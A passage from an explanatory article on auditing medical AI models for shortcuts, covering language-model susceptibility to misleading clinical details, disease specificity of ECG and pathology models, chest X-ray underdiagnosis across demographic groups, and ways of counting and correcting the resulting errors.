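|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| Main panel of 20 models | 1.6% | 88.7% | 89.7% | 8.4% |
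| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

Every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did. GPT-5.5 was the least susceptible, at 53.6%. Across all models, the detail increased how often the lure was chosen by 57.6 percentage points more than it did among clinicians (95% interval 50.2 to 65.2).

The gap is convincing, but whether all of it counts as error depends on the answer key. Physicians on the study team removed or revised cases in which the detail made the lure the most probable diagnosis. The independent check used the versions without the detail, and clinicians chose the intended answer 86.3% of the time. When the detail was included, barely more than half agreed with the key. Many doctors would dispute the key in the example, because malaria is a leading cause of fever in travellers returning from West Africa and a patient could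 die if it were missed. Clinicians may also have chosen "malaria" because exam questions seldom mention a detail such as a trip to Nigeria unless it is relevant to the answer.

The 21 cases were also unusually likely to show a large effect, because the models almost never chose the lure in them without the detail. Across all 100 cases, the three strongest models chose the lure 22.6% of the time without the detail and 50.7% with it. This 28-point increase is about half the increase on the 21 cases. The clinicians did not see the other 79 cases, so nobody outside the study team checked those answers.

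The wording of the request mattered almost as much as the detail. The three strongest models chose the lure in 25.6% of the cases that contained the detail when the instructions told them to give priority to common causes and discount vivid details, and in 73.5% when the instructions stressed rare and serious disease. An auditor should therefore run the edits with the exact instructions, settings and model versions the hospital will use. The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which a hospital might leave on, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since the tests in June 2026.

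## Checking whether the model detects the disease it names

A model can pass every test for reliance on age and sex and still respond to the wrong disease. Illnesses occur together, and different ones can change an electrocardiogram in the same way. A network trained to find a narrowed heart valve may therefore learn to recognize heart disease in general, or just patients who are very ill. A doctor who reads "narrowed valve" on the report cannot tell which of these the model has detected.

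To find this kind of misattribution, an auditor compares the model's score with many diagnoses besides the one it is meant to detect. In this specificity check, "specificity" refers to which disease the model detects, not the share of healthy people it leaves unflagged.

### The steps of a specificity check

1. Run the model on one record per patient, in a population with many kinds of illness.
2. List the diagnoses in those patients' records, grouping billing codes that describe the same disease.
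3. Measure how strongly the score is associated with each diagnosis, for example by its AUC for picking out the patients who have it.
4. Rank the diagnoses. The named disease should come out clearly ahead.
5. Do the same with a negative control, a similar model trained to predict something that should not produce the same ranking.
6. Repeat the ranking among patients who don't have the named disease.

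The last step is needed because even a perfect model's scores will be associated with other diseases. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have kidney failure, and 60 of those 100 also have anaemia, as do 90 of the other 900. A model that detects kidney failure perfectly and ignores anaemia would still have an AUC of 0.68 for anaemia. Among the 900 patients without kidney failure, its AUC for anaemia would be 0.50, whereas a model that responds to general ill health would probably still give the anaemic patients higher scores.

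### Five models of heart disease

Croon and colleagues (2025), in *Specificity of Artificial Intelligence-enhanced Electrocardiography for Cardiovascular Diagnosis and Risk Prediction*, checked five validated models that read electrocardiograms. Four of them each detect one condition: a weakly pumping left ventricle, a narrowed aortic valve (aortic stenosis), a leaking mitral valve or thickened heart muscle. The fifth detects structural heart disease as a whole. The researchers took one randomly chosen electrocardiogram from each of 233,689 people in four populations and compared the models' scores with the diagnoses in each person's records. The version published in *Circulation*, which the journal's podcast Circulation on the Run (2025) discussed that November, has "phenotypic selectivity" in its title instead of "specificity".

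All five scores were associated with the disease they were meant to detect, but they had similar or stronger associations with a broad range of other heart conditions. The models partly separated heart disease from other illness, since the odds of an association were 2.16 to 4.41 times as high for cardiovascular diagnoses as for other diagnosis groups.

The researchers also compared the models' patterns of association across all the diagnoses. The correlations between these patterns ranged from 0.65 to 0.99. Some similarity is unavoidable, because structural heart disease includes the other four conditions and even perfect detectors of diseases that occur together would have similar patterns. But co-occurrence alone doesn't easily explain why a score would be more strongly associated with another disease than with the one it was built to detect. The results were much the same for heart disease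 that patients developed later.

The negative control was a model that predicts sex from the electrocardiogram. It did not show the same preference for heart conditions, so not every network that reads these recordings produces the pattern. Sex is an imperfect control because it affects the risk of heart disease. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography for the identification of a sex-related cardiovascular risk continuum* (2025) used a sex classifier to study that risk. But that effect should have made the control look more like the heart models, so it doesn't weaken the result. Croon and colleagues also trained six experimental models for conditions outside the heart, and these did not show the heart models' pattern either.

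A model that predicts age would be a harder control, because older people have more heart disease of nearly every kind and an age model might well produce a similar ranking. To find out how much of the overlap comes from age, an auditor should include an age model or repeat the check among people of the same age.

Croon and colleagues conclude that these models are broad markers of cardiovascular disease, which challenges their use for yes-or-no diagnosis. An invented example shows how ordinary accuracy measures can miss the problem. Suppose a model for aortic stenosis gives these results in 1,000 people:

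| Group | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | 50 | 40 |
| Another heart disease | 150 | 90 |
| No heart disease | 800 | 80 |

The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 82%, but only 19% of the people it flags have aortic stenosis, while 43% have another heart disease. Its specificity would have been 90% if the developers had tested it only against people without heart disease, and 40% if they had tested it only against people with other heart diseases. An evaluation should also report specificity among people with other heart diseases, because cardiologists have to distinguish them from people with aortic stenosis.

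### Overlap with a biological cause

A good model should produce some of this overlap. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, so it cannot show a valve directly. When the aortic valve narrows, the left ventricle has to pump harder, and its muscle thickens and stiffens. A network can detect the narrowing only through effects like these, and high blood pressure can cause similar ones.

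*Correlation between artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram and echocardiographic features in aortic stenosis* compared one such model's scores with ultrasound measurements of the heart. The scores rose with the mass of the left ventricle (correlation 0.36), a measure of its filling pressure (0.36) and the size of the left atrium (0.42). The study concludes that the model reflects a combination of valve narrowing, impaired filling and thickened muscle. But age also correlated with the score (0.46), and it correlated with the ultrasound measurements about as strongly as the score did. These correlations can't show whether the model was estimating age or detecting changes in the heart that become more common with age.

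Genetic analysis can get around this difficulty because a person's genes do not change with age. *Deep learning prediction of left atrial structure and function from 12-lead electrocardiograms* used this approach to check whether a model captured anything about the heart beyond age, sex and body mass index. The genetic influences on the model's predictions overlapped moderately with those on the same features measured by heart MRI. The predictions were also associated with 12 regions of the genome, one of which contains a variant already linked to heart failure and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. This is good evidence that the model detects something about the heart, but it doesn't show that a model can distinguish one heart disease from another.

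Some apparent false alarms may also be early disease. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* describes a Mayo Clinic model for detecting a weakly pumping heart, which had an AUC of 0.93 when tested on 52,870 patients. Among people whose ultrasound showed no severe weakness, those the model flagged were 4.1 times as likely to develop it later as those it did not. However, the scores in Croon and colleagues' study also predicted many heart diseases other than those the models were built to detect. To argue that a model detects a particular disease early, its developers would need to show that flagged patients' risk is raised by a larger factor for that disease than for other diseases.

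How much it matters that the model names the wrong disease depends on how the hospital follows up. A full heart ultrasound for every flagged patient will probably reveal whichever structural problem is present. But if staff check only the aortic valve and send the patient home when it is normal, they could miss a failing ventricle that the model had, in a sense, detected.

### PheWASNet and co-detectability

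Hughes, Theurer and colleagues (2025), in *A deep learning phenome wide association study of the electrocardiogram*, trained a network to predict 1,243 conditions at once. They trained one version on data from 318,316 patients at Stanford and another on data from 542,858 patients at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles. A recording counted as positive for a condition if the patient's records contained the diagnosis code within 30 days of the recording.

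The network, PheWASNet, predicted 1,110 of the conditions significantly better than chance. With this many patients, even slightly better-than-chance predictions can be statistically significant, and Hughes and colleagues point out that age, sex, race and many comorbidities all affect the electrocardiogram. They therefore focused on 78 conditions with an AUC above 0.8 at Stanford and above 0.75 at Cedars-Sinai. After they removed the cardiovascular conditions and any that were subtypes of others on the list, 37 remained.

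They then tested whether the output for one condition could detect another. Write AUC(i → j) for the AUC of the score for condition *i* when it is used to pick out patients with condition *j*. Two conditions are co-detectable if

AUC(i → j) ≥ AUC(j → j) − 0.05 and AUC(j → i) ≥ AUC(i → i) − 0.05

PheWASNet's score for respiratory failure detected that condition with an AUC of 0.86, and its score for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had an AUC of 0.84. Each score also detected the other condition with an AUC of 0.84, about as well as that condition's own score did.

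The outputs for just four conditions could detect 35 of the 37, counting the four themselves.

| Output | Other conditions it detects | Share of those conditions' recordings that also have the first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory failure | 15, including sepsis, shock, delirium and malnutrition | 27–59% |
| Neutropenia (too few of one type of white blood cell) | 5, including leukaemia and fungal infections | 14–37% |
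| Chronic liver disease | 6, including jaundice and fluid in the abdomen | 13–75% |
| Kidney failure | 5, including fluid overload and gangrene | 34–51% |

Hughes and colleagues give two possible reasons for co-detectability: the conditions may occur in the same patients, or they may affect the heart in similar ways. A rough calculation suggests that co-occurrence alone does not explain the result for sepsis. About 34% of recordings with sepsis also had a respiratory failure diagnosis. If the respiratory failure score responded only to respiratory failure, its AUC would be about 0.86 for those recordings and 0.50 for the rest, or 0.62 overall. The actual AUC was 0.84, so the score must also be high for many patients with sepsis who have no recorded respiratory failure.

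Severe illness in general likely explains much of this. Heart rate alone had an AUC of 0.71 for sepsis, for respiratory insufficiency and for neutropenia. The researchers also built a simple equation for respiratory failure from five measurements, including heart rate. Its AUC was 0.75 for respiratory failure, 0.76 for sepsis and 0.80 for shock, so it detected two other conditions better than the one it was built for.

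Some evidence suggests that general ill health is not the whole explanation. Hughes and colleagues compared PheWASNet with SEER, an existing electrocardiogram score for the long-term risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. PheWASNet's AUC was 0.094 higher on average, and SEER did not outperform it on any condition for which PheWASNet's AUC exceeded 0.75. But SEER is a poor measure of acute illness, because a patient can have a low long-term risk of heart disease and still be critically ill with an infection. A better test would compare patients who have sepsis with equally ill patients who don't.

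### The menstrual disorders result

PheWASNet also appeared to detect menstrual disorders, with an AUC of 0.84. Patients with this diagnosis were 41 years old on average, compared with 62 for everyone else. Age alone had an AUC of 0.82, and a simple model using age, sex, race or ethnicity, and body mass index reached 0.92. Hughes and colleagues conclude that demographic information, which can be partly inferred from the electrocardiogram, could entirely explain the result.

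They are very probably right. The network needed only to recognize younger women, who could be identified more accurately from the hospital's own records. In a version that used only one of the 12 electrocardiogram leads, the AUC fell to 0.71 for menstrual disorders and from 0.74 to 0.58 for prostate cancer, the two especially large drops. Both conditions are confined to one sex, so the other 11 leads may supply much of the information about sex. An auditor could test whether the network detected anything beyond age and sex by measuring its AUC among women of the same age.

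A specificity check would not have exposed this shortcut. Menstrual disorders and lung transplants were the only two of the 37 conditions that fit none of the four groups. The menstrual score looks unusually specific when judged by co-detectability, because few other conditions on the list occur mainly in younger women. An auditor therefore also needs a demographics-only baseline.

Inaccurate diagnosis codes can cause the opposite mistake, making a specific model look unspecific. The AUC for heart failure with weak pumping was 0.87 when Hughes and colleagues used diagnosis codes, compared with 0.94 in earlier work that took the label from ultrasound reports. If doctors code the named disease less reliably than the diseases it is compared with, it will rank too low in a specificity check. This could also explain some of the overlap in Croon and colleagues' study. Where definitive tests exist,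 the auditor should use their results to label at least the named disease and the diseases ranked closest to it.

### Tumour biomarkers in tissue images

The same problem arises within a single disease. Doctors choose many cancer drugs based on biomarkers, which are molecular features of the tumour such as a mutated gene. Laboratories can test for biomarkers directly, but researchers have also trained neural networks to predict them from ordinary stained tissue slides, which would be faster and cheaper.

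In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) examined models that predict biomarkers from images of tumour tissue, using data from 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or endometrial cancer. They identified pairs of biomarkers that occur together unusually often or rarely. For each model that predicted one biomarker in a pair, they measured the AUC separately in patients with and without the other. They also measured each model's AUC separately by tumour grade, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

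Their clearest example comes from bowel cancer. Tumours with microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, often also have a mutation in the BRAF gene. According to the peer-review file published by Nature Biomedical Engineering, the AUC for predicting either feature dropped substantially when the researchers compared only patients with the same status for the other. The two features are biologically linked but call for different drugs. Microsatellite instability predicts a response to immunotherapy, while doctors treat the common BRAF mutation with drugs that block the proteins involved. A model that confuses the two could have a high AUC and still point to the wrong treatment.

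Correlations between biomarkers and grade can also differ between datasets. Mutations in TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours, were more common in high-grade endometrial cancers in one public collection (TCGA) but less common in another (CPTAC). One model trained on TCGA predicted TP53 mutations in high-grade tumours with an AUC of 0.70 in TCGA but 0.36 in CPTAC, which is worse than guessing. A reviewer asked whether the modelling approach was to blame, so Dawood and colleagues added two models based on TITAN, a large network pretrained on 330,000 slides.

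| TITAN-based model | TCGA, all tumours | TCGA, high-grade | CPTAC, all tumours | CPTAC, high-grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Predicts several together | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

The newer models did better but had the same weakness. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to 0.36 to a different association between grade and TP53 in the second collection. That can't be the full explanation, because a model cannot use grade to rank tumours that all have the same grade. Other features that vary among high-grade tumours, such as the cancer's subtype, may also have a different association with TP53 in that collection.

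In the breast cancer data, patients with and without each biomarker differed considerably in tumour grade but were similar in age and sex, so age and sex were not the main problem. When the researchers restricted the analysis to 717 White patients, the AUC for oestrogen receptor status, which guides hormone treatment, still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 in the lowest-grade tumours.

Grade is also a baseline for judging the networks, as age and sex are for other models. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk "shortcut learning" rather than detecting true biology* (2026) reports accuracy of just over 80% for the networks on some tasks, compared with about 75% for grade alone. Pathologists already record the grade, so the networks offer only a modest gain in accuracy. Dawood and colleagues conclude that such models are not ready to replace molecular tests but could, with caution,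 help decide whom to test first.

*Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, concludes that the slides do contain molecular information. But most of that evidence could be correct and still not show whether a network can tell one biomarker from another that usually occurs with it. To test this, researchers need enough tumours that have only one of the two.

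### Diagnostic overshadowing

Doctors also misattribute signs of disease through diagnostic overshadowing, in which they blame a new symptom on a patient's known condition and so fail to look for another cause. Researchers have mostly described it in people with mental illness, as in *"Although I'm mentally ill, that doesn't mean that I'm not also physically ill"* (2026), a study of patients' own accounts. The term also covers symptoms that clinicians blame on an existing disability, according to *Narcolepsy-like presentations in intellectual disability with comorbid epilepsy and obstructive sleep apnea* (2026).

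*Behind the Gaps*, a review of care for people with serious mental illness, cites a survey in which 20% of patients with a mental health condition reported overshadowing in primary care, meaning that clinicians attributed their physical symptoms to mental illness. Its example is breathlessness from chronic lung disease, which clinicians often take to be psychosomatic in these patients. *The silent struggle of ageing with SMI* reports that clinicians also frequently mistake menopausal symptoms for mental illness, which delays hormone treatment.

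*Diagnostic Overshadowing in Functional Neurological Disorder* describes a patient with weakness that doctors had attributed to a functional disorder, meaning a problem with how the nervous system works rather than visible damage to it. The patient's variable strength seemed to fit that diagnosis. A physiotherapist's electrical stimulation test then suggested another cause, and further investigation revealed a disease that was damaging the nerves.

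A model could learn overshadowing from its labels. If doctors seldom test breathless patients with schizophrenia for lung disease, the labels will make schizophrenia appear to lower the risk. A language model could also learn it from written case notes in which doctors attribute symptoms to an existing diagnosis.

The evidence that models do this is indirect. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, an experiment with written cases, addresses the related question of whether demographic cues alter a language model's diagnosis, and cites emerging evidence that they may. In the emergency cases described earlier, models recommended mental health assessments far more often for some LGBTQIA+ patients than for other patients with the same clinical facts. In the later experiment with misleading details, such as a recent trip abroad, models changed their diagnosis much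 more readily than clinicians did. These findings make overshadowing plausible, but the last two experiments varied social labels and background details rather than an existing psychiatric diagnosis.

To test for this, an auditor can add a psychiatric diagnosis to a record, as in the edits described earlier, and check whether the model still recommends the same physical tests. A change in the recommendations is not always a mistake, because an existing illness is sometimes the right explanation for the symptoms, and drugs such as antipsychotics have physical effects. For a model that detects lung disease from health records, the auditor can compare its sensitivity in patients with and without a psychiatric diagnosis. This comparison requires breathing tests for everyone in the sample, because the original diagnoses may contain the same mistakes as the training labels.

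## Counting over-diagnosis and missed disease

After finding a shortcut, an auditor still has to work out how many patients it harms. For each group, the auditor needs the number of people *N*, the share *p* who have the disease, and the model's sensitivity and false-positive rate at the hospital's threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the model flags.

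missed cases = N × p × (1 − sensitivity)

false alarms = N × (1 − p) × false-positive rate

The auditor also needs these figures for a comparison model without the shortcut, such as one retrained on balanced data. Every model makes some errors, so only the difference in errors between the two models can be attributed to the shortcut.

### Screening 10,000 women

Suppose a hospital screens 5,000 women before menopause and 5,000 after it, and 2% of each group have the disease. A model without a shortcut has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% in both groups. Another model gives higher scores to women who appear to be past menopause, perhaps because most of the sick women in its training data were older. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate 25% in women after menopause, compared with 50% and 3% in women before it.

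| Model and group | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut, before menopause | 80 | 20 | 490 | 14.0% |
| No shortcut, after menopause | 80 | 20 | 490 | 14.0% |
| Shortcut, before menopause | 50 | 50 | 147 | 25.4% |
| Shortcut, after menopause | 90 | 10 | 1,225 | 6.8% |

The shortcut raises false alarms from 980 to 1,372 and missed cases from 40 to 60. Since both errors increase, the shortcut is worse regardless of how many false alarms the hospital would accept to find one more case.

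The model misses half the younger women who have the disease, but its positive predictive values could mislead a doctor who sees only the flagged patients into thinking it works best before menopause. About one in four of the flagged younger women has the disease, compared with one in 15 of the flagged older women.

The problem would hardly show in the AUC either. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these error rates correspond to an AUC of 0.93 in each group without the shortcut. With the shortcut, the AUC is 0.92 for women past menopause and 0.91 for those before it.

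A difference in positive predictive value between groups is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. Among people aged 50 and over, *Advancing diagnostic equity through artificial intelligence chest radiograph screening for osteoporosis* reports positive predictive values from 37.5% in heavier men to 80% in underweight women, with sensitivity of at least 83.3% in every group. Osteoporosis is more common in thin older women, which could explain much of the range. There were also only 24 underweight women. In the invented example, the disease is equally common in both groups, so the whole difference comes from the model.

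Real counts are also imprecise when the numbers are small. With 100 sick women in a group, a measured sensitivity of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

### False alarms and over-diagnosis

After a false alarm, follow-up tests should show that the patient doesn't have the disease. They may reveal a different one, as with the flagged patients whose aortic valves were normal. In over-diagnosis, the abnormality is real but would never have harmed the patient. Follow-up tests confirm the abnormality, so the patient may have surgery or take drugs for years with no benefit.

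A model that favours older or sicker patients raises more false alarms among them because it also gives higher scores to those without the disease. It can increase over-diagnosis because these patients are more likely to die of something else before the disease causes trouble. Suppose an early disease starts to cause symptoms at a constant yearly rate *s*, and the patient's yearly rate of death from other causes is *d*. The share of cases that would never cause symptoms is then

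d / (d + s)

If *s* is 10%, this share is 9% for a patient whose *d* is 1% and 50% for a frail patient whose *d* is 10%. The model therefore finds more disease in the patients who would benefit least from a diagnosis.

In the screening example, suppose the disease would never cause harm in 40% of the women who have it after menopause and 10% of those who have it before. The model without the shortcut over-diagnoses 40 women and finds 120 whose disease would have harmed them, while the model with the shortcut over-diagnoses 41 and finds only 99 whose disease would have harmed them.

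False alarms can add to over-diagnosis when follow-up scans reveal harmless abnormalities unrelated to the disease. If this happens to 4% of the older women with false alarms and 1% of the younger ones, the shortcut raises the number of women over-diagnosed this way from about 25 to about 50.

A test set cannot reveal over-diagnosis, because every over-diagnosed patient in it counts as a correct result. Doctors usually can't identify these patients either, since nobody knows what would have happened without treatment. Researchers have to compare groups, ideally by randomly offering the model to some people and usual care to others, then counting diagnoses for years. If the model merely finds disease earlier, diagnoses under usual care will eventually catch up. A lasting excess in the group offered the model would indicate over-diagnosis.

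The chest X-ray studies at the centre of the debate about missed disease do not directly measure over-diagnosis caused by a demographic or comorbidity shortcut. Their data show whether an X-ray had an abnormality, but not whether the abnormality would ever have harmed the patient. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses "overdiagnosis" to mean a false alarm, and later studies have done the same.

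### Who chest X-ray models miss

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined. The collections held 707,626 images from 129,819 patients in total. The researchers focused on the networks' "no finding" output, which should be positive only if the X-ray shows none of the listed conditions. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a condition for whom this output was positive.

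In the collection from a Boston hospital, the rate of missed disease was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients insured through Medicaid. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms. If the networks had simply made more random errors for these patients, both kinds of error should have increased. The younger women in the screening example showed a similar pattern.

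Women and younger patients also had the highest underdiagnosis rates in the Stanford collection and the combined data. In the third collection, from a research hospital, the rates were highest for men and for patients over 80. But that hospital chose patients according to the illnesses it was studying, and its test set had only 37 "no finding" X-rays from patients over 80.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also measured how often patients with a "no finding" result were ill. This rate was lower for women and younger patients than for men and older patients, because a smaller share of them were ill to begin with. A "no finding" result can therefore be more reliable for young patients as a group, even though the model is more likely to miss disease in a young patient who has it.

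### How far the test data explain the gaps

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the experiment could not establish what caused these gaps. The groups differed in age and in how often they had each condition, and the experiment used one threshold for everyone. In the Stanford data, the share of X-rays labelled "no finding" was 7% to 9% for women over 40, depending on race, and 14% to 21% for women under 40. A model that reflects these rates will classify a larger share of young patients as healthy, including some who are ill, even if every label is correct.

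The labels may also be wrong, in the test data as well as the training data. Suppose 100 young patients have a disease, but doctors recorded it in only 70. One model finds 90 of the 100, including 27 of the 30 the doctors missed. A second model repeats the doctors' omissions, finding 63 of the recorded cases and none of the others. Measured against the records, both models have a sensitivity of 90%, and the first model's 27 extra detections count as false alarms. The true sensitivities are 90% for the first model and 63% for the second.

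Bernhardt and colleagues see a contradiction in the original argument. The measured gaps can be trusted only if the test labels are largely correct for every group. But the training labels came from the same source, so they would be largely correct too, and the model could not have learned to under-diagnose anyone from them. This is a strong objection to the claim that the networks learned doctors' mistakes. It doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a network can learn to rely on age from perfectly accurate labels.

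Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had acknowledged that their labels might contain doctors' errors, and argued that missing more disease in one group harms that group even if the disease is less common there. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that the harm may be the same whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. New thresholds can help when groups differ in how common a disease is, whereas wrong labels have to be replaced. In a second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (2022), Mukherjee, Shen and Liu raised the related problem of confounding.

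Later studies tested parts of this explanation. Black patients in the Stanford data were on average five to eight years younger than White and Asian patients. When Glocker and colleagues resampled the test patients to balance race, age and disease rates, the gaps in error rates shrank but did not disappear. The make-up of the test data therefore explains some of the gaps, but probably not all.

*From Detection to Mitigation (2025)* offers some evidence against label errors as the main cause. Radiologists' disagreement about the Stanford X-rays was generally low and similar across groups, though it differed somewhat more by age. But measuring disagreement can't reveal mistakes that all the radiologists make, such as a shared tendency to under-diagnose one group.

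Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) ran the most extensive test, in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They compared racial groups within each of two hospitals, using 117 chest X-ray models built on nine pretrained networks. No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC at either hospital. But the false-positive rate differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, typically by 6 per 100. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the lowest sensitivity.

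This is the pattern in the screening example, where the model ranks patients about equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores. Lotfinia and colleagues found it even in a network with random weights, so it doesn't depend on pretraining. The shift would appear if the model used each group's prior odds of disease, or if the groups really differed in other illnesses visible on the X-rays, and we cannot tell which from the error rates alone.

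A shift in scores explains the differences between age groups less completely. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence (2025)*, the AUC itself varied with age and was highest for patients aged 40 to 64 in all three collections tested. Very young children are an extreme case. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a review, describes software trained on adults that had an AUC of at least 0.97 for every condition tested in children. At its usual threshold of 15%, the software found half the collapsed lungs in children aged two or under. Lowering the threshold to 11% raised that share to only 60%.

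Comparing a model with radiologists on the same X-rays helps to separate the model's faults from those of the data, because hard cases and wrong labels affect the model and the radiologists alike. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 666 X-rays to compare three radiologists with CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with written reports. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better for the three findings the paper highlights, but the share of disease it missed varied more by age, sex and race than the share they missed.

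The comparison is useful but less certain than it looks, partly because the reference labels also came from radiologists, who may make the same mistakes as the radiologists being compared. Yang and colleagues also report p-values as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, which a rank-sum test on 666 patients cannot produce. They probably ran the test on 1,000 computer-generated resamples of the data as if these were independent observations.

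In the Boston collection, CheXzero's underdiagnosis rate was about 20 percentage points higher for women aged 18 to 40 than for women over 80. For an ordinary model tested on the same collection, *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* reports a gap of 26 points between the combinations of sex and race with the highest and lowest underdiagnosis rates. The corresponding gap at Stanford was 12 points. Comparing the best group with the worst exaggerates such gaps somewhat, because their measured rates would differ by chance even if the model worked equally well for everyone.

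### How wrong labels persist

Doctors could limit the harm by noticing when a model's output doesn't fit their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors would notice, using two experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified half as highly sensitive to a new treatment and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient recovered.

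The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with treatment and 20% without it, whatever their class. In the second, the treatment did nothing, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each class of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| Experiment | AI label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
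|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment works | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Treatment works | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Treatment does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Treatment does nothing | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The label clearly affected both the decisions and the ratings. Following it also gave the physicians less evidence against it. In the first experiment, they left on average only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. A doctor who investigates only the women a model flags has a similar problem, because the women it misses never get the tests that would reveal the error.

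These results may not apply directly to diagnosis. The label concerned response to treatment, and the physicians had no medical history or prior knowledge to check it against. They also had no reason to think the system was experimental, so trusting it may have been sensible at first. The participants were online volunteers who said they were doctors. The experiments didn't include a label from a human expert, so they don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular. But the physicians learned the outcome of each case immediately, which seldom happens in a hospital, and still did not correct the error.

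A mistaken diagnosis can then become training data. Suppose the screening hospital investigates only flagged women, and doctors accept 5% of the false alarms as real disease because the diagnosis seems plausible. The records will contain about 151 cases after menopause and 57 before it, and the 60 women the model missed will be recorded as healthy unless they return with symptoms. The odds of disease will seem 2.7 times as high after menopause, although the true odds are equal. A new model trained on these records could learn that difference. If the hospital tests the old model on the same records, it will measure a sensitivity of 100% in both groups, because the model flagged every recorded case.

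The strength of this feedback depends on how many diagnoses doctors make independently of the model. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a systematic review, attributes 12% of the instances of bias it catalogued to deployment and feedback loops. That figure reflects how often the literature reports such problems and doesn't measure how many patients they affect.

### Evidence from authorized devices

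Few developers appear to have measured what happens to patients after a model enters use. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) reviewed the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 to registered trials. Only three had been studied with a patient-centred main outcome, such as survival, serious illness or daily functioning. The true number may be higher, because they relied on public sources and did not systematically search for unregistered studies.

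For 28 of the 34 devices, the trial's main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Such a trial could detect false alarms and missed disease, but over-diagnosis would count as success. Showing who was missed would also require results by group. Nine of the 34 trials reported any subgroup analysis, and only four did so by age.

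## Correcting a shortcut and reporting what remains

Once an auditor has counted the patients a shortcut harms, developers can try to remove the shortcut. It makes sense to change the data first and the network's internal representation last, because changes to the data are easier to check and less likely to destroy the disease signal.

### Collecting the missing patients

If nearly all the sick patients in a dataset are old, the best correction is to add young patients with the disease and old patients without it. This weakens the link between age and the label. It also gives the network examples of the disease in young people, which no other correction can provide.

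The method assumes that the added patients resemble the existing ones in everything except age and disease. Developers often have to get rare cases from another hospital, and the network may then learn to recognize that hospital. This happened with the mammography model described earlier, whose British exams included extra cancers. Taking both sick and healthy patients from every added hospital reduces this risk.

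*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, compared how chest X-ray models performed for White patients and for patients who were both Black and insured through Medicaid. After a change to the training dataset, the gap in false-positive rates shrank by 68.7%, the gap in missed disease by 33.3% and the gap in sensitivity by 14.4%. Sensitivity and the share of missed disease always add up to 100%, so their gaps are identical in percentage points and would have shrunk by the same proportion. The study presumably measured relative differences instead, and an auditor should ask for the underlying rates.

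### Reweighting the patients already in the data

If no new patients are available, developers can change how much each existing patient counts in training. The weight for a patient with label *y* and attribute *a* is

w(y, a) = P(y) P(a) / P(y, a)

The top of the fraction is the share of people who would have this combination if the label and the attribute were unrelated, and the bottom is the share who actually have it. In the invented X-ray data, half the people have the disease and half are over 60, so the top is 0.25 for every combination.

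| Group | People | P(y, a) | Weight | People after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 60, disease | 400 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 250 |
| Over 60, no disease | 100 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Under 60, disease | 100 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 250 |
| Under 60, no disease | 400 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 250 |

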